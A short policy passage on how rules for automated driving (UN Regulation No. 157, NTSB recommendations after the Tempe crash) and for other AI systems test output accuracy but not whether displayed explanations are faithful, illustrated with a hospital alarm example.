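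UN Regulation No. 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to pass tests of their behaviour and to have a recorder that stores events such as activation, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres. The recorder helps investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but it does not have to store the reasons for a forecast. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board responded to the Tempe crash with recommendations on safety self-assessments by companies that test automated cars. NHTSA (2020), the federal road safety agency, answered the recommendations in a letter.

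None of these rules explicitly requires developers to test whether explanations are faithful, either on familiar data or after a distribution shift. The accuracy and robustness requirements apply to the system's output. A manufacturer could therefore show that its alarm remains accurate at a new hospital and display a plausible list of reasons with each alert, without checking that the alarm depends on those reasons.
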